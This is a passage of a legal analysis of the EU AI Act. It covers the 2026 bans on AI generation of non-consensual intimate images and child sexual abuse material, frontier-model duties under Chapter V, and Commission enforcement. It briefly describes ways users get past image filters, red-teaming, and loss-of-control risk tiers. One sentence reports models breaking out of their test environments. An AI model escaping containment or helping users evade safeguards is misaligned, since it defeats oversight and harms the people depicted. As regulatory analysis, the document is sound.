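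Slovenia's concern about duplication received a fuller answer. Under recital 15, the bans do not prevent prosecution under criminal law, but where a penalty under the AI Act is criminal in nature, Member States must respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same conduct. Victims also keep any remedies that national law gives them to protect their image, privacy and dignity. The new entries therefore overlap with other laws by design. This is in tension with the Commission's own test for new prohibitions, which requires a gap in other EU legislation. France's argument suggests how to reconcile the two, because existing laws dealt with offenders and platforms but did not keep the tools off the market.

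The Council adopted its mandate about two weeks after the deadline for comments, despite the legal question that Belgium had raised. Finland's prediction that the ban would delay the bill is harder to judge. The bill became law only days before the August deadline, which gave companies the short notice that Finland had wanted to avoid. But the negotiators also had to settle disputes over machinery, registration and the powers of the AI Office, so the ban may not have caused any delay.

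### The first days of application

The prohibitions began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Commission's first step that day was to send requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps on their services. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission asked how they had assessed the risks and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The Romanian news site Ziare.com explains in *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* (2026) that people often reach these tools mainly through app stores, and also through search engines. Article 5 applies to those who supply or use an AI system, so services that list other companies' apps are easier to regulate under the Digital Services Act.

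Virkkunen's position had changed by then. In the statement Ziare.com carries, she says removing content after the harm is done is not nearly enough, and that the Commission will not hesitate to hold providers to account if they do too little. This is close to the argument France had made in February.

According to UA.News, Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU remained accessible on the first day of the ban. Shortly before, 81 MEPs had called on the Commission to check whether such apps were still available, and to investigate AI providers, platforms, app stores and advertising services that broke the rules. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation Witness wanted oversight to cover payment services too.

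National enforcement was incomplete. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed their authorities fifteen months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission said it had written to national governments to urge them to act. These gaps matter less for Grok, which the AI Office oversees, than for a small app built on another company's model, because national authorities have to pursue such apps. Many countries will also have to deal with websites hosted outside the EU, which Entrevue expects to be one of the hardest problems.

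The law professor Philipp Hacker, quoted in Entrevue, expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to push large companies to think more about safeguards. This modest prediction fits the early evidence. A large company with a European business has much to lose from the Act's highest fines, but an anonymous website may ignore them.

Providers also had to comply without final guidance, because the Commission's guidelines on the two prohibitions were still a draft when the prohibitions began to apply. By early December, no authority had announced a fine under the new entries, and there were no reports of a court ruling on them. The meaning of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, on which the duties of general-purpose providers depend, is therefore still untested.

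## Do the 2026 prohibitions ban a capability?

Points (ba) and (bb) are only partly a capability ban. They outlaw apps made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without consent, and they outlaw the deliberate production of either by organisations that use AI. Both rules depend on purpose. But a company also breaches Article 5 if it sells an ordinary image generator that readily produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards, whatever the generator's intended purpose. This last rule is best described as a conditional ban on a narrow, well-defined capability.

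### What the two points cover

Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Under recital 12, the depiction of the person has to be realistic, but the setting does not. A lifelike nude of a real politician on Mars would count, but a cartoon of the same politician would not. The ban does not cover pictures of invented people, because they show no identifiable person.

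Point (bb) takes its definition of child sexual abuse material from a 2011 directive. It applies regardless of consent, and the child need not be identifiable. The only exception is where national law recognises a defence for people who handle such material legitimately. Recital 13 gives the examples of criminal investigations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Because the defence depends on national law, a company may be able to test its safeguards directly in one country but only indirectly in another.

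Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that, under paragraph 1b, an edit does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. Point (ba) therefore does not ban software that brightens an existing intimate photograph or replaces its background. Paragraph 1b applies only to point (ba), so point (bb) still covers the same edits to child sexual abuse material.

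On their own, the two points would cover almost any capable image generator, since someone can usually get it to produce prohibited material. Paragraph 1a limits them to three situations. A provider breaches them by supplying a system intended for such material, or by supplying one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaches them by using a system to make the material. Cuatrecasas says this is more detailed than either institution's position before the negotiations. Some commentaries still use the numbering of earlier drafts, so their references may not match the published law.

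### Intended purpose and deliberate use

The rule on intended purpose targets what *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, calls "nudifier" applications. The AI Act determines a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by calling its app an art tool in the terms of service if its advertisements promise to undress people.

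An app that lets adults make intimate images of themselves has a lawful purpose, because the person depicted consents. Under recital 12, its provider must distribute it in a way that allows consent to be reliably collected and demonstrated. Asking users to tick a box confirming that everyone in the picture has consented would probably not be reliable enough.

Whether a deployer breaches Article 5 depends on why they use the system. A deployer who gets around a chatbot's strong safeguards to produce prohibited images breaches it, even though the chatbot itself is legal. A travel agency that makes beach scenes using an image generator with weak safeguards does not, and neither does a deployer whose system produces a prohibited image by accident.

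The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. A man who uses AI at home to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image for his own amusement is therefore not a deployer, and only other laws, such as criminal law, can apply to him. Entrevue overstates the ban's scope by saying it covers any deliberate use of AI for these purposes.

### When an ordinary image generator is illegal

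Under the rule on general-purpose products, an authority must prove both that the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the prohibited output a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, and that the system lacks adequate safeguards.

Any of the listed features can make the output foreseeable. For example, a model may have learned anatomy from nude photographs, or an app may have a tool for changing the clothes in an uploaded picture. The test is what a careful provider would expect, so a company cannot defend itself by saying it never considered the possibility. After the Grok scandal, few providers of realistic image editors could claim that they didn't expect such output.

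The law does not define "reproducible". It most naturally means that users can get the result again by repeating the same steps, so a one-off image would not be enough. But image generators work partly at random, and a request that fails ninety-nine times may succeed on the hundredth. If each attempt is free and takes seconds, a determined user will still get the image. An authority could reasonably call that reproducible, but the law sets no success rate, so the Commission's final guidelines or the courts will have to decide what counts.

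The output must also be obtainable "without requiring significant technical modification". Rewording a request until it gets past the filter does not modify the model, so the provider has to anticipate it. Retraining the model on thousands of new pictures almost certainly is a significant modification, and the original provider would not be responsible for the result. A small add-on file that changes how the model behaves and takes a minute to install is harder to classify. Recital 12 uses the same phrase to limit which attempts at circumvention the safeguards must withstand.

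The safeguards must be "reasonable and adequate". Under recital 12, they must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The recital's examples include removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. A provider will need test results to show that its safeguards work.

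Article 5 requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output, which is stricter than the recital's standard of sufficiently reducing its likelihood. A recital cannot override an article, but a court would probably still treat a very low failure rate as reliable prevention, since no filter is perfect and a literal reading would ban almost every image generator.

Because the standard refers to the state of the art, it can rise without an amendment. A filter that was adequate in December 2026 may not be adequate two years later. The best available safeguards may also not work well enough. Because recital 12 requires both conditions, a provider in that position could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors do no better. Unless a court excused the provider by relying on the word "reasonable", it would have to reduce the model's ability to produce the material or keep the system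 off the EU market.

Finally, the provider must be able to correct misuse that it observes or others report. If users start sharing a way around the filter, the provider has to block it. According to recital 12, a company that keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, might also have to track and report misuse, as far as data protection law allows.

This duty to correct fits awkwardly with the rest of Article 5. "Placing on the market" means a system's first supply, but reports of misuse come later, so a company could argue that it did nothing illegal on the day of release. Accepting that argument would leave the duty with almost no effect, so a court would have good reason to reject it. Paul, Weiss writes that the prohibited practices had to cease by 2 December 2026, which implies that the ban also covers systems already on sale.

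### One image model, four releases

Suppose a company trains a model that creates and edits realistic photographs. The training data includes nude photographs, so the model can edit an uploaded picture to make the person in it appear nude. The company could release this model in four ways.

| Release | Legal? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| An app advertised for undressing people in photographs | No | Its intended purpose |
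| A general image service with strong filters | Yes | Adequate safeguards |
| A general image service with weak filters | No | Foreseeable output and inadequate safeguards |
| Open weights that anyone can download and run | Depends on the release | Whether the company has supplied a system, and whether the safeguards survive the download |

The undressing app would still be banned with better filters if its purpose stayed the same. To avoid the ban, the company would have to turn it into a different product, for example one that edits pictures only of people who have verifiably agreed.

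The service with strong filters runs on the same model. It screens requests and finished images, and the company hires testers to attack it before release. If a tester obtains one prohibited image after weeks of effort, the service probably remains legal, provided the company fixes the weakness. If the company ignored a trick that thousands of people were using, the service would be hard to distinguish from the one with weak filters.

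The weak filter blocks the word "naked" but not its synonyms or misspellings. An inspector could test this with a photograph of a colleague who has agreed to take part. The colleague's consent would make that image lawful, but the service never asked for consent and would have produced such an image of anyone. The authority could therefore establish a breach without finding a victim.

Unlike the other releases, open weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) raise the question of whether Article 5 applies. Article 5 covers only AI systems, and Article 2(1)(a), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), names providers of AI systems and providers of general-purpose models separately. A company that publishes only weights can therefore argue that it is not covered. But the European Parliament and Council mention open-source releases in recital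 12 when they discuss the safeguards of AI systems, so they expected the ban to reach some of them. The clearest case is a release that includes the software and interface needed to make pictures. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to systems covered by Article 5.

If the release counts as a system, the company has few safeguards available, because it cannot screen requests on other people's computers. A separate filter program offers little protection if users can disable it by deleting a line of code. Training the model to refuse is harder to undo, though how much harder varies by model. The safest course is to remove nude photographs from the training data, so that the model never learns to produce them well.

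Recital 12 makes some allowance for open releases, because corrective measures have to be reasonable given how the company distributes the system. The company cannot recall copies already downloaded, but it can replace the version on its own page and ask hosting sites to take down the old one. This allowance covers only correction after release, so the company still needs adequate safeguards at the start. Anyone who later builds a public image service on the downloaded weights becomes the provider of a new system and must meet the same conditions.

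Under the same prohibition, the company offering a web service can therefore keep the capability and add safeguards, while the company releasing its model openly may have to remove it from the model.

### Capability ban or use ban?

The provider of the service with weak filters breaks the law even if it sells the service for editing holiday photographs and no customer has ever misused it. The authority has to prove what the system can readily produce and what its safeguards lack, but not a bad purpose or any harm. Under point (a), by contrast, a system's skill at manipulation is not enough for a breach. Points (ba) and (bb) are the only entries in Article 5 that depend expressly on a system's capabilities.

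Several descriptions of the ban fit this reading. Kitson (2026) writes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) uses the term "conditional ban". Commissioner Virkkunen went further and said, in a statement carried by Ziare.com, that the Act bans the tools that make the abuse possible. That is accurate for nudification apps, but a general image service can stay on the market if its safeguards work.

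The main argument that the 2026 prohibitions ban only a use relies on recital 12, which leaves providers free to go on "developing the technical capabilities" that image, video and audio generators need. On this view, the legislature regulated only what people do with the technology. The recital is good evidence that the prohibitions do not ban development, which Article 5 does not regulate anyway, but it does not settle whether the rule on supply depends on capability. It protects the general ability to make images and does not mention the ability to make the prohibited kind.

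A second argument is that the law targets an output. Point (ba) covers a system that "generates" the material, rather than one that could, and capabilities are only one of five features that may make the output foreseeable. This is a fair description of the wording. But a system must be able to generate the material to do so reproducibly, so the capability is always necessary for a breach, though never enough by itself.

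Supporters of the use-ban reading can also point out that criminal law already covered most of the output, so the ban could be seen as making companies help prevent known crimes. Large-scale harm had also occurred before anyone drafted the ban. But neither fact changes what a provider must do, and the provider of a general image service may have committed no crime. The ban will apply equally to a system released in 2030 that has not yet harmed anyone.

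On balance, points (ba) and (bb) combine two use bans with a conditional capability ban. The two use bans, which cover intended purpose and deliberate use, resemble the older entries in Article 5. The rule on general-purpose systems is linked to capability because whether a provider complies depends on what its product can do and how well the provider has guarded against it. The ban is conditional because good safeguards make the product legal even if it keeps the capability. A court could narrow the ban by reading "reproducible" strictly or by accepting modest safeguards as reasonable, but either would change how often the rule applies more than what kind of rule it is.

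### Reusing the wording

Legislators could apply much of paragraph 1a to other harms with few changes. Its separate treatment of providers and deployers would work for most products, since it holds a company responsible for its safeguards without punishing customers who use the product lawfully. The duties to follow the state of the art and correct reported misuse are not specific to sexual material, and neither is the limit on responsibility for significant technical modifications.

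Forged identity documents would be an easy case. A new point could prohibit AI systems that generate realistic passports or driving licences without the issuing authority's permission, subject to the same three situations. An inspector can recognise a fake passport on sight, and a developer can train a filter to block one. A tester could send a thousand requests and count how many succeed, which would give "reproducible" and "demonstrably" a clear meaning.

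Cloned voices are a harder case because a recording of a daughter asking her father for money would sound the same in a scam as in a radio play. Legislators could prohibit cloning a voice without the speaker's consent, since point (ba) already includes a consent requirement. But that would not really be a ban on fraud, because it would cover many harmless imitations and miss fraudsters who invent a voice.

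The wording is least effective when no single output is harmful. A stalker might ask an AI system where a photograph was taken, which gyms are nearby and when they close. Each answer is harmless on its own, but combining them is dangerous. An output filter would have nothing to recognise, and a tester would not know which result to reproduce. Detecting abuse across a whole conversation might help, but paragraph 1a starts from material the law has already defined.

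Even with sexual images, a provider cannot always recognise the prohibited ones, because a picture does not show whether the person in it consented. A general image service can refuse to make any intimate images of real people, and few of its customers will lose anything they need. Other harmful requests are harder to refuse outright. A locksmith and a burglar, for example, may want the same explanation of how a lock works. When most of the people asking have good reasons, refusing everyone deprives many more of them of something they need.

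Point (bb) also relies on a definition the EU had agreed fifteen years earlier and on existing national defences. For a harm without an agreed definition, legislators would first have to write one. They could try to limit how well a system may perform in a test instead of describing a prohibited output, but paragraph 1a does not provide for such a limit.

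## How does the Act already deal with dangerous capabilities in frontier models?

The AI Act deals with the capabilities of frontier models in Chapter V, which applies to general-purpose models rather than to the systems built on them. Developers of the most capable models must test for large-scale dangers and reduce them, but the chapter does not ban any particular capability. The developer first judges how much risk is acceptable, and the European Commission can review that judgement. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers could keep a dangerous model off the EU market without amending Article 5.

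### Which models the rules cover

Chapter V places its strictest duties on models with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises as models improve, and an older model can drop below it without becoming any safer. The definition does not refer to any particular skill, so a model can meet it without being good at hacking or biology.

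A systemic risk is one specific to these capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because foreseeable harm is enough, developers cannot wait for an incident before addressing a risk. The Commission, by contrast, left hypothetical incidents out of its first yearly review of the prohibitions.

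Nobody can compare a model with others until it exists, so Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as multiplying two numbers). A common rule of thumb for large language models estimates this number by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. Doubling the parameters brings the total to 1.8 × 10^25, well over it.

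A developer can do this calculation before training starts. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using seven criteria in Annex XIII. They include the size of the model and its training data, the types of input and output it handles, and its number of users. The Commission presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The criterion closest to a test of danger covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. When the EU's code of practice for these models appeared in 2025, the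 experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter cited OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model with systemic risk, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### What their developers must do

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
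- They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

The article does not specify how far a developer has to reduce a risk before releasing its model. The detail is in a code of practice that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote the voluntary code, and the Commission and the AI Board consider it an adequate way to show compliance. The code's safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), describes how a company that signs the code should manage systemic risks from development onwards.

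A signatory must always examine four risks: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It must also look for other risks that its model might pose. For each risk, it develops scenarios of how harm could occur, tests the model and estimates the risk.

The signatory then compares the result with its own criteria, which include "systemic risk tiers", or levels of increasing danger. For example, a signatory might put a model in its first tier for cyberattacks if the model can find known flaws in ordinary websites, in the second if it can help an expert break into a well-defended network, and in the third if it can break in without human help. The signatory has to justify these tiers and describe the safeguards each one requires. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached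 so far.

A rival could define its tiers differently, reserving the top one for models that can attack several power grids simultaneously. It could then sell a model that can break into networks on its own with lighter safeguards. Both companies would have to explain their choices and would be expected to use methods that are at least state of the art, but the code sets no common limit.

Under the code's fourth commitment, as it appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to "deciding whether or not to proceed" with the development, release or use of a model based on whether they find its risks acceptable. If they find the risks unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again. In effect, signatories promise not to release a model they consider too dangerous, which is close to a conditional capability ban whose terms each company sets for itself.

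Outsiders have some oversight of the process. The company must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Independent evaluators must also test the model, although the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. Neither the code nor Article 55 requires the company to wait for the Commission's approval.

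### Who has signed, and who need not

In April 2026, the Commission's list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

A company that does not sign the code must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could accept that a signatory had kept to its own tiers and still find that the tiers were too lax.

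Open-source models can be exempt from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Chapter V therefore clearly applies to a company that publishes only the weights of a model with systemic risk, but it is doubtful whether Article 5 does.

It is less clear how far the duties apply before release. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and signatories to the code assess risks throughout the model's life. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company preparing a release would be unwise to rely on this exclusion, since it must finish its tests by the release date. A company that trained a powerful model and used it only in its own laboratory would have a better argument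 that Chapter V did not apply.

A model can cause damage before anyone sells it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission's first enforcement steps followed incidents in which models broke out of their test environments.

### What the Commission can do

Only the Commission can enforce Chapter V, which it does through the AI Office. Suppose a developer has released a model that can break into well-defended networks, and claims its safeguards stop customers from using it that way.

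The Commission can begin by requesting information from the developer under Article 91. The developer must hand over its test results and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance, and it risks a fine if it refuses or gives incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Article 92 does not mention unreleased models, and a company could object on the basis of the exclusion in Article 2(8).

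If the experts get past the safeguards in an afternoon, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask the developer to add mitigation measures, provided the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to withdraw or recall the model, or to restrict it, for instance by offering it only to vetted security firms. The Commission can make any of these requests only where "necessary and appropriate". The developer may avoid a request by offering its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

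The powers in Article 93 are not drafted very consistently. The provision on bringing a developer into compliance mentions Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties for general-purpose models, but not Article 55. To demand better safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation that raises serious concern. The provision on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition, so on a literal reading the Commission could take the harsher step without an evaluation. A court would probably expect good evidence anyway.

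The Act also defines recall only for AI systems. Recalling a model that runs on the developer's servers presumably means switching off access in the EU, while recalling a model with open weights could only stop further distribution.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that breaches Article 55 or ignores an Article 93 request. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must first present its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so the Commission has less scope to act against those models for now.

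### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission used its powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late for the first batch, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, says that developers with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

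More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. One concerned the safety and security of models, including independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, so that figure is not a count of the frontier developers under scrutiny.

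The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Commissioner Virkkunen's explanation that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The lack of a request may therefore mean that a company has cooperated, and does not show that the Commission considers its models safe.

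The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation. The Commission soon used sharper language. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly over specific incidents.

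The Commission was still reviewing the replies in mid-October, according to Arab 48. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of safety incidents and their effects in the EU. These are all requests for information, so they don't yet show how the Commission would decide that a model was too dangerous to stay on the market.

The AI Office's ability to answer that question depends partly on its staff. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff members worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, and the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate advises the AI Office on testing (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine advanced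 models itself, according to etailment.

### How this differs from a prohibition

The table compares Chapter V with a hypothetical entry in Article 5 that banned a frontier capability.

| | Chapter V | A prohibition in Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Models with systemic risk | AI systems, as the article now stands |
| Limit on capability | The developer sets it and the Commission can challenge it | The legislature sets it |
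| Effect of a decision | One developer must change or withdraw one model | The rule binds every supplier from its start date |
| Enforcement | The Commission alone | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems |
| Changes to the rules | Delegated acts for the threshold and criteria, legislation for the duties | Legislation |
| Highest fine for companies | 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million | 7% of turnover or EUR 35 million |

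If the Commission recalled one model that could break into networks, a competitor could keep selling an equally capable one until the Commission opened a second case. The competitor would have good reason to expect such a case, but it could argue that it had better safeguards or chose its customers more carefully. A prohibition would set the same rule for both companies in advance. It would also leave less room to consider differences between them, unless the legislature made the ban conditional on safeguards.

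The Commission can adapt parts of Chapter V faster than the legislature can amend Article 5. Articles 51(3) and 52(4) allow it to change the compute threshold, add benchmarks and update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act. For example, it could lower the threshold to 10^24 operations if developers learned to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. This would bring more companies under the duties in Article 55 without changing those duties, so the Commission could not use a delegated act to ban models that exceed a certain level of hacking skill.

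Under Article 56(9), the Commission may also lay down common rules for carrying out the duties in Article 55 if the AI Office finds the code of practice inadequate. Such rules could perhaps replace the companies' own tiers with shared ones. But these rules would have to implement a duty to assess and mitigate risk, and a flat ban on a capability would be hard to present as mitigation.

A developer with a worldwide turnover of EUR 20 billion faces a fine of up to EUR 600 million for breaching Chapter V and up to EUR 1.4 billion for breaching Article 5. Under Article 99, which sets the fines for prohibited practices, a breach need not be intentional or negligent, but authorities consider both intention and negligence when setting the amount. In either case, losing access to the EU market could cost the developer more than the fine.

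### Do these powers make a prohibition unnecessary?

Virkkunen says the EU already has enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control, Arab 48 reports. When enforcement began, she called the Act a "clear, risk-based and durable framework", as quoted in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

This view has considerable merit, because many dangerous capabilities are also useful. A hospital may want to hire a security firm whose AI can break into its network, so that it can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. Under Chapter V, the Commission can allow that service while demanding better controls from a company that sells the same capability to anonymous customers. Samwald and colleagues likewise encourage methods that reduce a specific risk while preserving beneficial uses, such as medical research. A ban would need exceptions for all such uses, and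 the legislature would have to foresee them.

Chapter V also covers dangers that nobody has listed. If tests revealed an unexpected way for a model to cause mass harm, the developer would have to deal with it at once, and the Commission could intervene without waiting for an amendment. Even the 2026 ban on sexual material, an amendment that passed quickly, did not apply until more than eight months after the Council adopted its mandate.

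Critics can object that the company most eager to release a model also decides when it is too dangerous. Competition makes this worse, because a developer with strict risk tiers may lose customers to one with looser tiers. The Commission can challenge a weak tier, but it first has to understand a model that the developer knows far better. The code requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods, which should raise the standard over time but offers no protection if the whole industry comes to accept too much risk.

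The Commission is also likely to act late. It may learn of a problem only after the model's release, and then has to gather information, perhaps evaluate the model, and hear from the developer, while the model could remain available. This delay matters little for a fault the developer can correct, but it could be disastrous if the model's weights are public or the first misuse causes mass casualties.

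A prohibition would only partly solve this problem. Article 5 does not require approval before release either, so an authority would usually discover a breach after the system was on sale. The authority would also need skilled testers, probably the same ones the AI Office needs now. But the developer would know before release that the product was illegal, and would not be free to decide that the remaining risk was acceptable.

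The powers in Article 93 are also discretionary. The Commission "may" request a recall, and it might hesitate if a popular product or a trade dispute were at stake. Enforcement of a prohibition would still be discretionary, since authorities choose which cases to pursue. But more authorities could act, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach could complain. Under Chapter V, only companies that build products on general-purpose models have a formal right to complain about a model, though the scientific panel can raise an alert and employees can report breaches.

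Where good safeguards can contain a capability, Chapter V already does much of what a conditional ban would do, and a ban would mainly add a common standard and higher fines. The case for a prohibition is stronger where no available safeguard is good enough, because the Commission can remove a particular model from the market, but Chapter V does not bar all developers in advance from putting such a model on the market.

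## Could a ban on a frontier capability be written into the list?

The European Parliament and the Council can write a new prohibition into Article 5 in any form the EU treaties allow, and they can use the same regulation to change the provisions that now limit Article 5. They did so in July 2026, when they added the two prohibitions on sexual material and rewrote parts of Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. Most obstacles to a capability ban are therefore drafting choices that an amendment could change. The few exceptions come from the treaties or from the difficulty of measuring what a model can do.

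### Systems and models

Every entry in Article 5 refers to AI systems, so a company that publishes only a model's weights can argue that the prohibitions do not apply to it. Legislators could close this gap by writing "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model" into a new entry. The Act's definitions would need little change. Article 3, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, already defines "placing on the market" for both systems and models, but it defines "putting into service" only for systems, so a ban on putting a model into service would need a new definition.

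The enforcement rules would also need to change. National authorities supervise AI systems, and Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V. Neither power clearly covers a model that breaches Article 5, which is in Chapter II, so legislators would have to give the AI Office the power to enforce the ban. They would also have to say whether the 7% cap on fines for prohibited practices or the 3% cap for model developers applied. Putting the limit in Chapter V would avoid these problems, but the limit would not be on the Article 5 list, and the lower cap would apply unless legislators raised it.

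Article 5 also prohibits "practices", and a capability is not obviously a practice. But supplying a product with that capability is something a company does, and the 2026 prohibitions already treat it as a practice when safeguards are missing. In its first yearly review, the European Commission also flagged systems "intended or capable of" generating sexual deepfakes. It used only "intended" for systems that facilitate fraud, so it has not applied the broader wording consistently.

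### Research and development before release

Besides the exclusion for work before release in Article 2(8), developers are protected by Article 2(6), which excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). This exclusion continues while scientists are using the AI.

A company can therefore train, test and keep a model that it expects to be dangerous without breaching Article 5. But the exclusions do not cover everything a company does internally, because "putting into service" includes a company's own use. If a developer in Paris lets all its staff use an unreleased system for their daily work, a capability ban could arguably apply. The developer might reply that this use is part of developing its next model.

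The European Commission accepts that the boundaries are unclear. In the *Explanatory Memorandum* to its 2025 Omnibus proposal, it promised to prioritise guidance on both exclusions, including how they apply to early drug research. Legislators could go further and narrow the exclusions, but they would then have to justify restricting the freedom of scientific research, which Article 13 of the EU Charter protects. The Commission acknowledges in the same memorandum that the Act already restricts this freedom and the freedom to conduct a business, and considers the restrictions proportionate.

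Even if legislators removed both exclusions, a development ban would have limited reach because many leading developers train their models outside the Union. The Act applies to a foreign company when it offers AI in the Union or when people there use its system's output, but EU officials cannot inspect a data centre in Texas. The EU could instead refuse to let companies sell models that they had trained in breach of its rules. A 2024 regulation takes this approach to forced labour and will ban products made with it from the EU market, wherever the work took place.

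### Military and national security uses

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells the same chatbot to an army and to the public must therefore still follow the Act when it supplies the public.

Legislators have much less freedom to change this exclusion. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each Member State, and the treaty bars the EU from legislating under its common foreign and security policy. A prohibition in Article 5 of the AI Act could stop a company from selling an autonomous hacking system to criminals, but it could not stop an army from building one for its own use. Member States would have to agree on such a limit among themselves, for example in an arms control treaty.

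### A list built on fundamental rights

Because recital 28 justifies the prohibitions by referring to EU values and fundamental rights, an opponent of a ban on AI that helps make weapons could argue that such a ban does not belong in Article 5.

This argument has little legal force. A recital explains the articles already adopted and does not limit what legislators may adopt later. Article 1 of the Act also lists protecting health and safety among its aims, along with fundamental rights. The 2026 recitals describe AI that generates intimate material without consent as a severe risk to health and safety as well as to rights. They justify the two prohibitions by citing eight articles of the Charter, from human dignity to the rights of the child. Legislators who wanted to prevent mass casualties could cite the Charter's rights to life (Article 2) and physical integrity (Article 3).

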